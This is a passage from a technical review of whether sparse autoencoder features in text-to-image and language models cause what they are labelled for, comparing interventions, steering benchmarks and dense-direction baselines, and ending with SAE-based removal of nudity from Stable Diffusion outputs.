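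Some of the labels are easy to test, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" for feature 9. Others are vague, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure" for feature 5110. The label for feature 5114, "Feature sensitivity focused on sneakers", partly describes the feature rather than anything visible, which may lower the label's similarity to pictures of sneakers. The team has label-based scores only for down.2.1, because it found the labels unsatisfactory in the other three blocks, where the effects are subtler.

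The team then compared each label with several sets of images, including those it made by adding the feature alone on an empty prompt.

| Images compared with the label | Mean CLIP similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Empty-prompt interventions with the feature | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Images that strongly activate the feature | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Images generated from the label as a prompt | 0.25 | 0.03 |

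The interventions' score of 0.19 is the best single piece of evidence here that the features do what their labels suggest. GPT-4o labelled each feature from images that had activated it and never saw images from an intervention, so each label is in effect a prediction of what the feature would produce. If chance gives 0.12 and the highest score one can expect is 0.25, the interventions score a little over halfway between the two, and the activating images about 70 per cent of the way.

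The standard deviation of 0.04 measures how much scores vary across features; the uncertainty of the mean is far smaller. A feature two standard deviations below the mean would score 0.11, no better than random images. A minority of features may therefore have directions that produce nothing like their labels, so a user who picks one feature from the dictionary cannot rely on the average.

The score supports the claim that adding the feature makes the content appear, but only under the unusual conditions of the empty-prompt test. It doesn't measure whether removing the feature from an ordinary image would remove the content. The baseline of random images is also fairly easy to beat. A stricter test would compare each label with images made by adding some other feature.

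To measure sensitivity, the team selected the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each label from a sample of 1.5 million prompts, generated the images and checked where the feature was active.

| Share of the image on which the feature is active | Prompts close to the label | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0% | 60% of images | 6% |
| More than 10% | 40% of images | 0.3% |
| More than 30% | 27% of images | 0.1% |

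Features are about ten times as likely to be active when the prompt fits their label, but in four out of ten images made from such prompts, the feature is not active anywhere. The team suggests that some labels are imprecise and that SDXL Turbo sometimes fails to follow the prompt. There may also be fewer than 100 prompts that fit a rare concept.

If neither explanation applies and an image shows sneakers while the sneaker feature is inactive, that feature cannot have produced them, and the model must have another way of drawing sneakers. The model is therefore unlikely to always need a feature with low sensitivity, even if adding that feature reliably produces the content.

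### The professor sloth

The case study of the prompt "A cinematic shot of a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a BBQ ..." is the most useful example of what a successful or failed intervention looks like, which averages do not show. The team scaled each block's nine most active features up and down and checked by eye whether the changes matched each feature's heat map and top images.

In down.2.1, several features correspond to phrases in the prompt, and reducing their activations changed the matching part of the image.

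| Feature | What it responds to | Effect of pushing it down |
|---|---|---|
| 4539 | The professor sloth | The sloth's face, in the style of a 3D animation, disappears |
| 4751 | Wearing a tuxedo | The sloth wears a different type of suit |
| 1226 | Wearing a tuxedo | The shirt changes |
| 567 | People at a party | The people in the background disappear |
| 4608 | Umbrellas and tents | The umbrellas and tents disappear |
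| 1674 | Chains of lights | The chains of lights disappear |
| 3119 | Party decorations | Some of the lights disappear |
| 2345 | Celebration backgrounds | Some of the lights disappear |

The ninth feature, 2881, shows that heat maps can be misleading about what a feature represents. Its top images show costumed characters at festive scenes, but in this picture it was active on the suit, which would suggest a clothing feature.

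Three features affected the lights, so the picture has no single "lights" feature. An experimenter who removed only feature 3119 and still saw some lights could wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect on them. Pushing down the tuxedo features gave the sloth different clothes, so they seem to influence what it wears but not whether it wears anything. A test that checked only whether the sloth was clothed would have missed this effect.

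The up.0.1 features are harder to match with words in the prompt, but their effects are among the most convincing in the study. Decreasing feature 500 made the scene lighter and increasing it added shadow, while feature 2727 did the reverse. Feature 3936 shifted colours towards blue in one direction and orange in the other. Edits that only disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce opposite results in the two directions.

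In up.0.0, the features for party decorations (3603), the upper part of a tent (5005), suit buttons (775), an animal's lower jaw (153), collars (1550) and booties (564) all had the expected effect. Features 2221, 2648 and 1604 did not. The team lists no interpretation for 2221, so its effect could not be compared with a label. Feature 1604 responds to the right-hand part of the image, and it is unclear what strengthening or weakening that would look like. Only 2648, the pavilion feature mentioned earlier, is a clear counterexample. The tent feature in the same block, which responds to a similar kind of structure, passed the same test.

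The weak effects in mid.0 may have a similar explanation to those of feature 1604. Several mid.0 features mark places or parts, such as the left border of the main object (5102), the bottom right of faces (4755) and the chest (1935). Surkov and colleagues suggest that some of them may encode how objects relate to each other. If so, the right test would be whether objects move or change shape, because looking for new content would show very little.

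These results come from one prompt, and the team chose the features because they were already highly active on it. Effects should be easier to find in this setting, which makes the pavilion failure stronger evidence. To guard against hand-picked examples, the team also published interventions on the first and last few features of each dictionary. These features are effectively a random sample because each SAE starts training from random values.

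### How a feature can respond without producing

Two vectors define each SAE feature. A row of the encoder determines when the feature is active, and a column of the decoder determines what an intervention adds. Surkov and colleagues start training with the two vectors the same, but they can diverge during training. Even if they stayed the same, a feature's effect would still depend on what later layers do with the decoder direction.

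A feature can perfectly indicate that an object is present and still have no effect on a given part of its appearance. Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation vector $h$ has two entries and that later layers draw stripes according to $F(h) = 3h_1$, ignoring $h_2$. Feature A has the direction $(0, 1)$ and perfectly indicates tigers, with an activation of 10 whenever there is one. Feature B has the direction $(1, 0)$ and an activation of only 2. When there is a tiger, $h = (2, 10)$ and the stripe score is 6. Removing feature A leaves $(2, 0)$ and the score stays at 6, while removing feature B leaves $(0, 10)$ and the score falls to 0.

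The gradient formula gives the same answer, since the gradient of $F$ is $(3, 0)$ and its dot product with A's direction is zero. The activation measures how much of a direction is present, while the gradient measures how much the rest of the network responds to it, so a stronger signal in the activations need not mean a larger effect when someone intervenes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* makes this point about language models, where researchers usually find the features behind a behaviour by looking at activations.

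A feature may also be an intermediate step in computing something else, so changing it affects the output in a way its label doesn't suggest. The clearest demonstrations come from language models.

### Input and output features in language models

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the text a model receives, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it generates. They studied Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models and gave each feature two scores.

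Both scores start from the "logit lens", which applies the model's own final step, the one that turns activations into scores for possible next tokens, to a feature's decoder direction. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on the list. For the output score, the team ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list and calculated

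$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

where $r$ is the token's rank among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ is its probability.

Feature 9508 in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. At moderate strength, it did not steer the text towards the concept. At high strength, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", so the feature seems to promote what usually follows the word rather than the word itself. Feature 8827 in layer 22, whose list consists of forms of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

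Among 100 random features from every layer, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Features in between had low scores on both.

The output score also helped the team choose features for steering. When they discarded features with an output score below 0.01, about 60 per cent of the total, the average number of tokens from the feature's list in each generated text rose by about 0.4, from a starting average of between 0.5 and 0.6. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular because it counts the same tokens whose probability the output score measures.

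AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent check because a language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The filtered features scored about three times as high as the SAE results published by the benchmark's creators. But Arad and colleagues also beat those published results without any filter. Choosing features by their output, with the best filter, raised their own unfiltered scores from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, or by roughly 90 and 20 per cent. The rest of the threefold gap comes from differences between the two evaluations.

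*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, in tests of several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour did not give the best steering.

### Are more interpretable dictionaries better for steering?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity, and scored each SAE as a whole on interpretability and steering. To score interpretability, they had a language model write a description of each sampled feature and use it to predict which new texts would activate the feature. To score steering, they used the AxBench procedure.

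The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30. This means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs was also the better one for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features, and it disappeared among those with more than 500. The SDXL Turbo dictionaries have 10 or 160 active features, but the models and tasks are too different to use these numbers to make predictions about them.

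In the same paper, the team also selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. The percentage improvement in steering from this selection had a correlation of −0.07 with interpretability, which is indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't tell us how interpretability relates to the final steering score. An SAE that steers well from the start has less room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could be near zero even if interpretable SAEs still steered somewhat better after selection. The weak correlation of 0.30 is safer to rely on.

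### Responding and producing in image models

Arad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues studied only language models. Their methods do not transfer directly, because an image model has no vocabulary onto which a researcher could project a decoder direction. The closest counterpart to the output score is the empty-prompt test for down.2.1, and the closest counterpart to the input score is the similarity between a feature's label and the images that activate it. Their averages were close, at 0.19 and 0.21, which looks better than the results from language models. However, Surkov and colleagues report only averages, so it is unclear whether the same features did well on both.

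Xu and colleagues address the problem more directly in their experiments on diffusion transformers, because they choose a feature only by what activates it and then test what it produces. For each feature, they collect the 64 image patches that activate it most strongly, encode them with SigLIP 2 and average the embeddings, giving more weight to patches with higher activations. They then pick the feature whose average best matches a description such as "red dress" and add its decoder direction to the model's activations where the dress appears. Their benchmark covers 100 target concepts in ten contexts each, for a total of 1,000 cases.

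The average similarity to the description rose by 0.014 to 0.033 for all 15 dictionaries tested, in all three model settings and with both methods of matching the text. These averages use the best strength for each case, and many individual cases could still have failed. Still, the gains are good evidence that in these models the patches that activate a feature are a useful guide to what its direction will produce.

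The results depended considerably on how the team matched text to features. A search with the full description "red dress" can pick a feature that responds mainly to dresses of any colour. Subtracting the encoding of "dress" from that of "red dress" steers the search towards the colour. With the same dictionaries, this raised the average gain on SANA-Sprint, a one-step version of SANA, from 0.022 to 0.031. In some cases where a feature appears not to produce a concept, the search may therefore have picked the wrong feature.

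The better match did not consistently reduce unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture. Xu and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because they select features by the patches that activate them, while the side effects depend on what the decoder direction adds back into the model.

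## How do sparse features compare with neurons, dense directions and a changed prompt?

A feature's decoder direction can move an image towards a description, but so can methods that need no SAE. These include changing individual neurons, rewriting the prompt, and adding a dense direction, which is a steering vector computed directly from the difference between two sets of activations. If these methods worked equally well, SAE features would still be causes of what appears in the image, but there would be little reason to single them out. Surkov and colleagues compared features with neurons and dense directions in SDXL Turbo. Xu and colleagues compared them with dense directions and changed prompts in diffusion transformers, and their results were less favourable to the features.

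### Moving features from one image into another

The earlier example of the pig and the bunny comes from RIEBench (representation-based image editing benchmark). Surkov and colleagues took its pairs of prompts, which differ in one visual aspect, from PIEBench, another image editing benchmark. Here the original prompt describes the bunny and the edit prompt describes the pig. SDXL Turbo generates one image from each prompt, in four steps and from the same noise, and then generates the bunny again with features transferred from the pig.

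To find the features that belong to each animal, the team uses a segmentation model, Grounded SAM2, to mark the pig in one image and the bunny in the other. For every feature, they average the activation inside each mask over all positions and denoising steps. They then calculate a score:

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}}$$

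Here $s_\rho^{\text{pig}}$ is the average activation of feature $\rho$ on the pig, and the sums run over all features in the dictionary. Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activation, so the score is positive when that share is larger on the pig than on the bunny. An invented dictionary with three features shows how this works.

| Feature | Activation on the pig | Activation on the bunny | Share on the pig | Share on the bunny | Score |
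|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fur | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Long ears | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The fur feature is twice as active on the pig, but its share is the same in both images, so it scores zero and the team doesn't change it. To move one feature in each direction, the team would add the snout feature and subtract the long-ears feature. In the real benchmark, the ranking pools features from all four blocks, and most of the selected features come from up.0.0 and up.0.1.

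The score uses only activations, so transferring a high-scoring feature might not make the bunny more like a pig.

For most kinds of edit, the team adds the top features where they were active in the second image and subtracts the bottom features inside the mask of the original object. When the edit adds an object, the original image has nothing to mask, so the team uses the second image's mask for both adding and subtracting features. When the edit deletes an object, the team takes all the features from the original image and compares those on the object with those on its surroundings. They then work inside the object's mask, subtracting the object's features and adding those of the surroundings.

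The team repeats the transfer with different numbers of features and different strengths, then plots CLIP similarity to the edit prompt against LPIPS distance from the original image. A method does better if it reaches higher similarity at the same distance.

For each of nine edit categories, the team wrote segmentation queries by hand for the first 50 examples and generated both images with a fixed seed. They kept an example only if the images showed all the relevant content and the masks selected exactly that content. This left 296 examples.

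| Edit category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Change object | 36 |
| Add object | 27 |
| Delete object | 43 |
| Change content | 21 |
| Change pose | 20 |
| Change colour | 30 |
| Change material | 26 |
| Change background | 46 |
| Change style | 47 |

The check removes pairs that SDXL Turbo draws wrongly, so the results apply only to edits the model could already make from a prompt. With only 20 or 21 examples for pose and content, small differences between methods in those categories are weak evidence that one method is better.

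### Features against neurons

The neurons in this comparison come from the same four blocks. Each block has 51,200 neurons across ten MLP layers, which are small fully connected networks that process every position separately. The experimenters therefore had ten times as many neurons to choose from as SAE features. Typical neuron values differ in size from layer to layer, so the experimenters rescaled them before ranking the neurons. These values can also be negative, so they ranked the neurons by the absolute difference in value between the two images.

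SAE features did better than both neurons and the dense baseline in every category except object deletion. Changing neurons could still produce a good range of CLIP similarities and LPIPS distances. These results are consistent with each neuron taking part in many directions, since changing enough neurons can then produce the content but also changes more of the picture.

The comparison is at equal LPIPS distance, which matters because one SAE feature can represent a direction that the network builds from many neurons. Comparing equal numbers of features and neurons would favour the features for that reason alone.

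In object deletion, a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the image. This probably happens because the original prompt still mentions the object during the intervention and the mask covers only its old position, so the model can draw it elsewhere. If so, the features did contribute to the object at the masked position, but the model could still draw the object without them there.

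### What does the SAE add to a dense direction?

The dense baseline in RIEBench is simple. Inside the masks, the team adds the update that the block computed for the pig and subtracts the update that it computed for the bunny. At a strength of 1 and at a position covered by both masks, this gives

$$\Delta D^{\text{bunny}} + \big(\Delta D^{\text{pig}} - \Delta D^{\text{bunny}}\big) = \Delta D^{\text{pig}}$$

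The baseline replaces the bunny's update with the pig's. Unsurprisingly, this works, and Surkov and colleagues call the baseline "highly effective". They also note that at a strength of 1, transferring more SAE features brings the result closer to the baseline, except for the reconstruction error.

The SAE equations show why. Each update is the sum of its active features, the decoder's offset and a reconstruction error $e$. If an experimenter adds all the pig's features and subtracts all the bunny's, the offset cancels and the result is

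$$\Delta D^{\text{bunny}} + \sum_\rho \big(S_\rho^{\text{pig}} - S_\rho^{\text{bunny}}\big)\,\mathbf{f}_\rho = \Delta D^{\text{pig}} - e^{\text{pig}} + e^{\text{bunny}}$$

This is the pig's update with the bunny's reconstruction error instead of the pig's. Moving every feature therefore does nothing that the dense direction can't do, and the SAE only splits the same change into parts.

The difference between the two updates includes whatever makes the animal a pig, but it can also include a slightly different outline, pose or shade of light. Lowering the strength of the dense direction shrinks all of these together. With an SAE, an experimenter can adjust only some of them, for example changing the snout and leaving the light as it is. The better results at equal LPIPS distance suggest that the top-ranked features contain a disproportionate share of the requested edit, while the rest of the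 difference mostly changes the image in other ways.

That is good evidence that the dictionary divides up the activations in a way that matters for the output, but weaker evidence about any single feature. Some settings move 160 features at once, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether each one had the effect its label suggests. A feature with a misleading label could easily go unnoticed.

The procedure also requires an image made from the edit prompt. That isn't a problem for testing causes, but it would make the procedure a roundabout way to edit images, because the user would already have a picture of the pig.

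### Choosing one feature from a description

Researchers can choose a feature for an edit in several ways. They can label every feature in writing and search the labels, as with the GPT-4o descriptions for down.2.1, but this requires thousands of descriptions that may be vague. They can also compare activations between paired images, which avoids labels but requires a second image. Xu and colleagues use this kind of comparison to find features for artistic styles, but for their main benchmark they wanted to choose a feature from a text query alone.

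Their method, D-Scope, is the search described earlier, which matches a text query to the patches that activate each feature. The team collects at most one patch per image and leaves out any feature that is active in fewer than 64 different images. They call a search with the full description direct retrieval, and a search that first subtracts a reference query contrastive retrieval. With $t$ as the SigLIP 2 embedding of a text, the contrastive query for "red dress" is

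$$r = \frac{t(\text{"red dress"}) - t(\text{"dress"})}{\lVert t(\text{"red dress"}) - t(\text{"dress"}) \rVert}$$

Suppose embeddings have two entries, one for "dress" and one for "red", with "dress" at $(1, 0)$ and "red dress" at $(0.8, 0.6)$. A feature for dresses of any colour has the average $(1, 0)$, and a feature for red things has the average $(0, 1)$. In direct retrieval, the dress feature scores 0.8 and the red feature scores 0.6, so the method picks the dress feature, which doesn't affect the colour. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" and rescaling to unit length gives a query of about $(-0.32, 0.95)$. The red feature then scores 0.95 and the dress feature scores −0.32.

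The benchmark's 100 target concepts fall into five categories of 20: colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as straight or curly hair), and local state or geometry (such as a closed or open umbrella). In half of the 1,000 cases, the prompt does not specify the attribute. In the other half, it names a conflicting one, which makes the case harder because the feature has to counteract the prompt. For the query "rose in full bloom", one prompt mentions a single rose in a garden, and the reference query is "rose". The other mentions a closed rose bud, and the reference query is "rose bud".

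Xu and colleagues ran the benchmark on two one-step models, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and on the multi-step SANA model. For SANA, they reused the SAEs from SANA-Sprint.

### One feature against a dense direction and a changed prompt

The team compared the chosen feature with two references that use information unavailable to the feature search. The first was an image generated with the same noise from a full prompt for the edited scene. The second was a dense direction. To compute it, they took the average activation over the object in the new image, subtracted the average over the object in the original image and scaled the result to length one. They added this direction inside the same mask as the SAE feature, with the same range of strengths.

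The table below shows the gain in SigLIP similarity between the query and a crop around the object, and the LPIPS change outside the object. An unedited image scores zero on both.

| | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain on the object** | | | |
| Changed prompt | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Dense direction | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| One feature, best dictionary, contrastive | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
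| One feature, average dictionary, contrastive | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| One feature, average dictionary, direct | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| **Change outside the object** | | | |
| Changed prompt | 0.393 | 0.290 | 0.421 |
| Dense direction | 0.147 | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| One feature, best dictionary, contrastive | 0.166 | about 0.055 | 0.242 |

With the best dictionary, a single feature reached 86 per cent of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint, 78 per cent on Nitro-1-PixArt and 86 per cent on SANA. The averages over all 15 dictionaries were 79, 69 and 82 per cent. This is a strong result for one feature out of 18,432, chosen without using the image that the dense direction comes from. It suggests that these dictionaries usually contain a direction fairly close to the requested change.

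Any large disturbance might raise the score a little, especially since the team picks the best of ten strengths for each case. The published comparison doesn't include a random direction, which would be the obvious check. But comparing direct with contrastive retrieval helps to rule this out as the explanation for the gains, because the choice of feature would not matter so much if any large disturbance had the same effect. With the same dictionaries, masks and range of strengths, contrastive retrieval did better than direct retrieval in all 45 comparisons, and its average gain on SANA was 44 per cent higher.

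On Nitro-1-PixArt, however, contrastive retrieval raised the gain by only 11 per cent. It reduced the change outside the object for 14 of the 15 dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt and for 8 on SANA-Sprint, but increased it for all 15 on SANA. Colours and textures were relatively easy to change with one feature, while states and shapes, such as an open umbrella, were harder.

Rewriting the prompt is the simplest option, and it gave larger gains than the best SAE feature on all three models. But it also changed more of the surrounding picture, from 1.7 times as much on SANA to more than five times as much on Nitro-1-PixArt. A user would therefore have reason to prefer an internal edit only if they want to keep the rest of the picture, for example to get the same photo with a red dress. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompt rewriting, which was tried once per case, without a choice of strengths.

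The smaller disturbance more likely comes from the mask, which the features and the dense direction share, than from the SAE, because the dense direction has the same advantage. On both SANA models, the dense direction had a larger gain than any of the 15 dictionaries with contrastive retrieval and changed less outside the object. On Nitro-1-PixArt, all 15 dictionaries changed less outside the object than the dense direction, but they also achieved less on the object.

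The scoring may slightly favour the SAE features. SigLIP 2 is used to select the feature, set its strength and measure the gain, so any quirk in how it matches text to images could help the SAE feature at all three steps, but the dense direction only at the last two.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

RIEBench shows SAE features outperforming dense directions, while D-Scope shows the opposite. They use different models and also compare different methods, which may explain much of the disagreement.

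In RIEBench, the dense edit copies the whole update position by position, including any differences in outline or pose between the two images. Xu and colleagues average over the object first, which largely cancels details that vary between positions and leaves a single direction for a property such as redness. Their dense direction is therefore a better-targeted alternative to features. Editing with features was also easier in RIEBench, where many features could be changed and the second image helped to select them, whereas D-Scope edits one feature selected with only a text query.

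The evidence so far does not show that SAE features are stronger or more selective than a well-made dense direction, but they do have practical advantages. Xu and colleagues build the index of patches once and can then search it for any description, whereas a dense direction requires a new pair of images for each case. A person can also look at the patches to see what kind of content activates a feature before using it, while a dense direction has nothing comparable to inspect.

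If a dense direction turns a dress red, some difference between the two sets of activations affects the colour, but that difference may combine several things. With an SAE feature, researchers can look at the patches where it activates, predict its effect and then test the prediction.

### A dictionary can reconstruct well and still be nearly empty

A search can only find features that the dictionary contains. To see how training affects which features those are, Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs, one for each combination of two models, five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. The three types are TopK; L1, an older design that penalizes the sum of the activations; and JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

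The most extreme example is a TopK SAE for layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt. It explains 0.9997 of the variance in the activations, but fewer than 300 of its 18,432 features (1.5 per cent) were active during the last 256,000 activation vectors of training. In a random sample of 184 features, only one was active in at least 64 of 1,000 images.

Explained variance can be misleading in this way because it is based on squared error. If a few directions account for most of the variation in a layer, an SAE can score highly by capturing those directions and little else. The remaining variation may be tiny but still affect the image.

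Similarly, in all 30 matched comparisons between layers, the SAEs for layer 26 explained less variance than those for layer 2 but used more of their features. An uncentred TopK SAE for layer 26 of Nitro-1-PixArt, for example, explained 0.943 of the variance and used 56 per cent of its features. A researcher who picked a layer by reconstruction alone would choose layer 2 and have very few features in use to search.

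One remedy, called centring, is to start training with the decoder's offset at the average or geometric median of the activations. This raised the share of features in use in every matched comparison. For the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs in the steering tests, it made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many features available for the search, and the average gain improved in 22 of 24 comparisons.

But having more features to search did not always help. With contrastive retrieval on Nitro-1-PixArt, a centred TopK dictionary with 18,189 searchable features had an average gain of 0.0185, while a centred JumpReLU dictionary with 1,726 had a gain of 0.0213. The smallest dictionary, with 373 searchable features, had a gain of 0.0162. Excluding three of the dictionaries with the fewest features, larger dictionaries tended to do worse on this model and somewhat better on the SANA models.

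These results make it risky to conclude that the model has no direction for a concept just because a search failed, since the SAE may have missed it. The steering tests also use only layer 14, so another layer might have worked better.

### Matching features to concepts under supervision

In *CASL* (Concept-Aligned Sparse Latents), the researchers instead name a concept first and then learn which features go with it. Their experiments use models that generate faces, dogs and churches without a text prompt, so they provide only indirect evidence about text-to-image models.

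The researchers first train an SAE on activations from the U-Net's bottleneck and freeze it. For each concept, such as smiling, they then train a linear map from the feature activations $z$ to a change in the model's activation:

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta$$

One part of the training loss uses CLIP to reward edits that move the image in the direction from "face" to "smiling face". Another part penalises other changes to the pixels. Training uses 1,000 real images for each concept. The features with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$ then count as the concept's features.

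To test a concept, the team keeps only its top feature, multiplies its activation by a strength $\alpha$ and passes the result through the map. With $w_i$ as the column of $W_\Delta$ for feature $i$, the change is

$$\Delta h = \alpha\, z_i\, w_i$$

Unlike the other experiments, this one adds $w_i$, a vector trained to produce a smile, instead of the feature's decoder direction. The SAE feature only determines where and how strongly $w_i$ is added. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the feature is active in useful places, but it doesn't show that the feature's own contribution to the activation produces smiles.

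The team measures success with the Editing Precision Ratio. Classifiers score each image for the target attribute and for many other attributes before and after the edit, and the ratio is

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{other}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the average absolute change in the target's score, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the average absolute change across the other attributes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the smile score changes by 3 and the others change by 0.75 on average, the ratio is 4. Because the formula uses absolute changes, an edit that removed a smile would score just as high as one that added it. The team also reports CLIP similarity to the target description, which provides the needed check on direction.

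| Attribute | No edit, reconstruction only | Best other method | *CASL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Beards | 0.76 | 2.06 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

*CASL* has the highest ratio for all five attributes, but only the lead for smiling is large. Each average comes from 32 images, and the scores vary widely between images, so the small lead for big noses could easily be chance. The other five methods are for image editing, and none is an ordinary SAE feature chosen without supervision, so the table cannot show how much supervision improves on the kind of feature that Surkov and colleagues or Xu and colleagues use.

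Using more features helped the team detect smiling but made their edits worse. A simple classifier trained on feature activations recognised smiling with 67 per cent accuracy using the top feature and 99 per cent using the top 16. But the ratio for smiling fell steadily as the team edited more features at once. The larger total edit does not fully explain this fall, because the ratio stayed nearly constant when they edited a single feature more strongly. The extra features evidently contain information about smiling, but editing them also affects other attributes.

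Supervised selection has also improved results in language models. SAEs did worse than simple baselines in the original AxBench tests, but *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that SAE features chosen with labelled data came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. Prompting still worked better.

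## Where in the model do features affect the image?

Almost all the edits described so far take place inside the denoiser. Other researchers have trained SAEs on the encoded prompt that the denoiser receives, and some of their edits are just as striking. But these edits are weaker evidence about how the model generates images, because they change only the denoiser's input. The location of an edit within the denoiser also matters, since the four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied in SDXL Turbo respond very differently to interventions.

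### Editing an image embedding

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) used Kandinsky 2.2, an open-weight model whose denoiser is guided by a CLIP image embedding. This embedding is a single vector of 1,280 numbers that summarises what a picture shows. Normally, another network predicts it from the prompt. Daujotas instead took the embedding of an existing picture, edited its SAE features and used Kandinsky to generate a new picture from the result.

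Daujotas trained the SAE on embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. About 105,000 of its 163,840 features were dead, and the remaining 58,000 or so included features for golden retrievers, times of day and "there being two of something". The SAE's reconstructions captured 88 per cent of the variance, but pictures generated from them looked worse, so Daujotas added the reconstruction error back after each edit. Daujotas does not report how many features were active per picture. As one reader commented, the 88 per cent means little without that number, because an SAE with no limit on active features can reconstruct almost perfectly.

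To see what each feature does, Daujotas added it to a standard template picture at 7.5 times the highest activation found in the embeddings. A human rater judged 200 randomly chosen results and found that 88 per cent clearly showed the intended change. The features that failed to show up tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts. This suggests that adding a feature is usually enough to produce its content, and the random sample makes the evidence better than a set of selected successes would be. A control in which the rater saw pictures made with the wrong feature would make it stronger still.

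The labels are a weaker test here than in SDXL Turbo. Google's Gemini wrote them using both the pictures that activate a feature and the edited template, so any match between label and effect is partly due to the label being based on that effect. The rater called 63 per cent of 200 labels good or great.

Daujotas also found that a picture usually activates many features for similar concepts, but raising just one of them far enough changed the picture without a noticeable loss of quality. A successful edit therefore shows that a feature can produce a concept, but many other features may have contributed to it in the original picture.

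### Editing the encoded prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To add or remove a concept, they write it as a short text, pass that text through the text encoder and the SAE, and add the result to the encoding of the user's prompt:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W^{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\text{ENC}(x_C)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the encoded prompt, $x_C$ is the encoded concept text, ENC is the SAE's encoder, and $\lambda$ is the intervention strength, which is negative for removal. For nudity, the concept text was a list of nine related terms.

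Nothing in this formula picks out a single feature. The SAE for this task allows 32 active features per token, and the edit uses all of them. Since the decoder computes $W^{\text{dec}}s + b_{\text{pre}}$, the formula is the same as

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \lambda\,(x'_C - b_{\text{pre}})$$

where $x'_C$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the concept text's encoding. At a strength of −0.5, the method subtracts half of an approximate copy of the encoded terms, less the decoder's offset. An obvious control would be to subtract the encoded terms directly, without an SAE. None of the methods in the comparison does this, so the results don't reveal how much the sparse features contribute.

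The method itself works well. The table below gives the share of images in which an automatic detector found nudity. I2P is a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and the adversarial prompts come from four sets designed to get past safety measures. A negative prompt describes what the model should avoid. TraSCE combines a modified negative prompt with gradient calculations.

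| Method | I2P | Adversarial prompts, average |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.8% | 88% |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 27% |
| TraSCE | 0.45% | 5.8% |
| SAE on the text encoder | 0.36% | 4.3% |

On I2P, the negative prompt did almost as well as the SAE. The SAE's advantage is much clearer on the adversarial prompts. These are also the fairer test, because the SAE was trained on the I2P prompts, and the chosen layer, dictionary size and strength were the ones that gave the lowest rate on I2P.

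The detected share fell steadily as the edit grew stronger, from 2.59 per cent at a strength of −0.1 to 0.36 per cent at −0.5. It also depended on the layer edited, ranging from that 0.36 per cent at the best layer, the tenth of twelve, to 3.85 per cent at the worst one tested. The edit had modest side effects. On ordinary captions, similarity between image and prompt fell from 31.3 to 30.8 on a scale of 100, and 22 volunteers who compared edited and unedited versions of harmless images preferred each about equally often.

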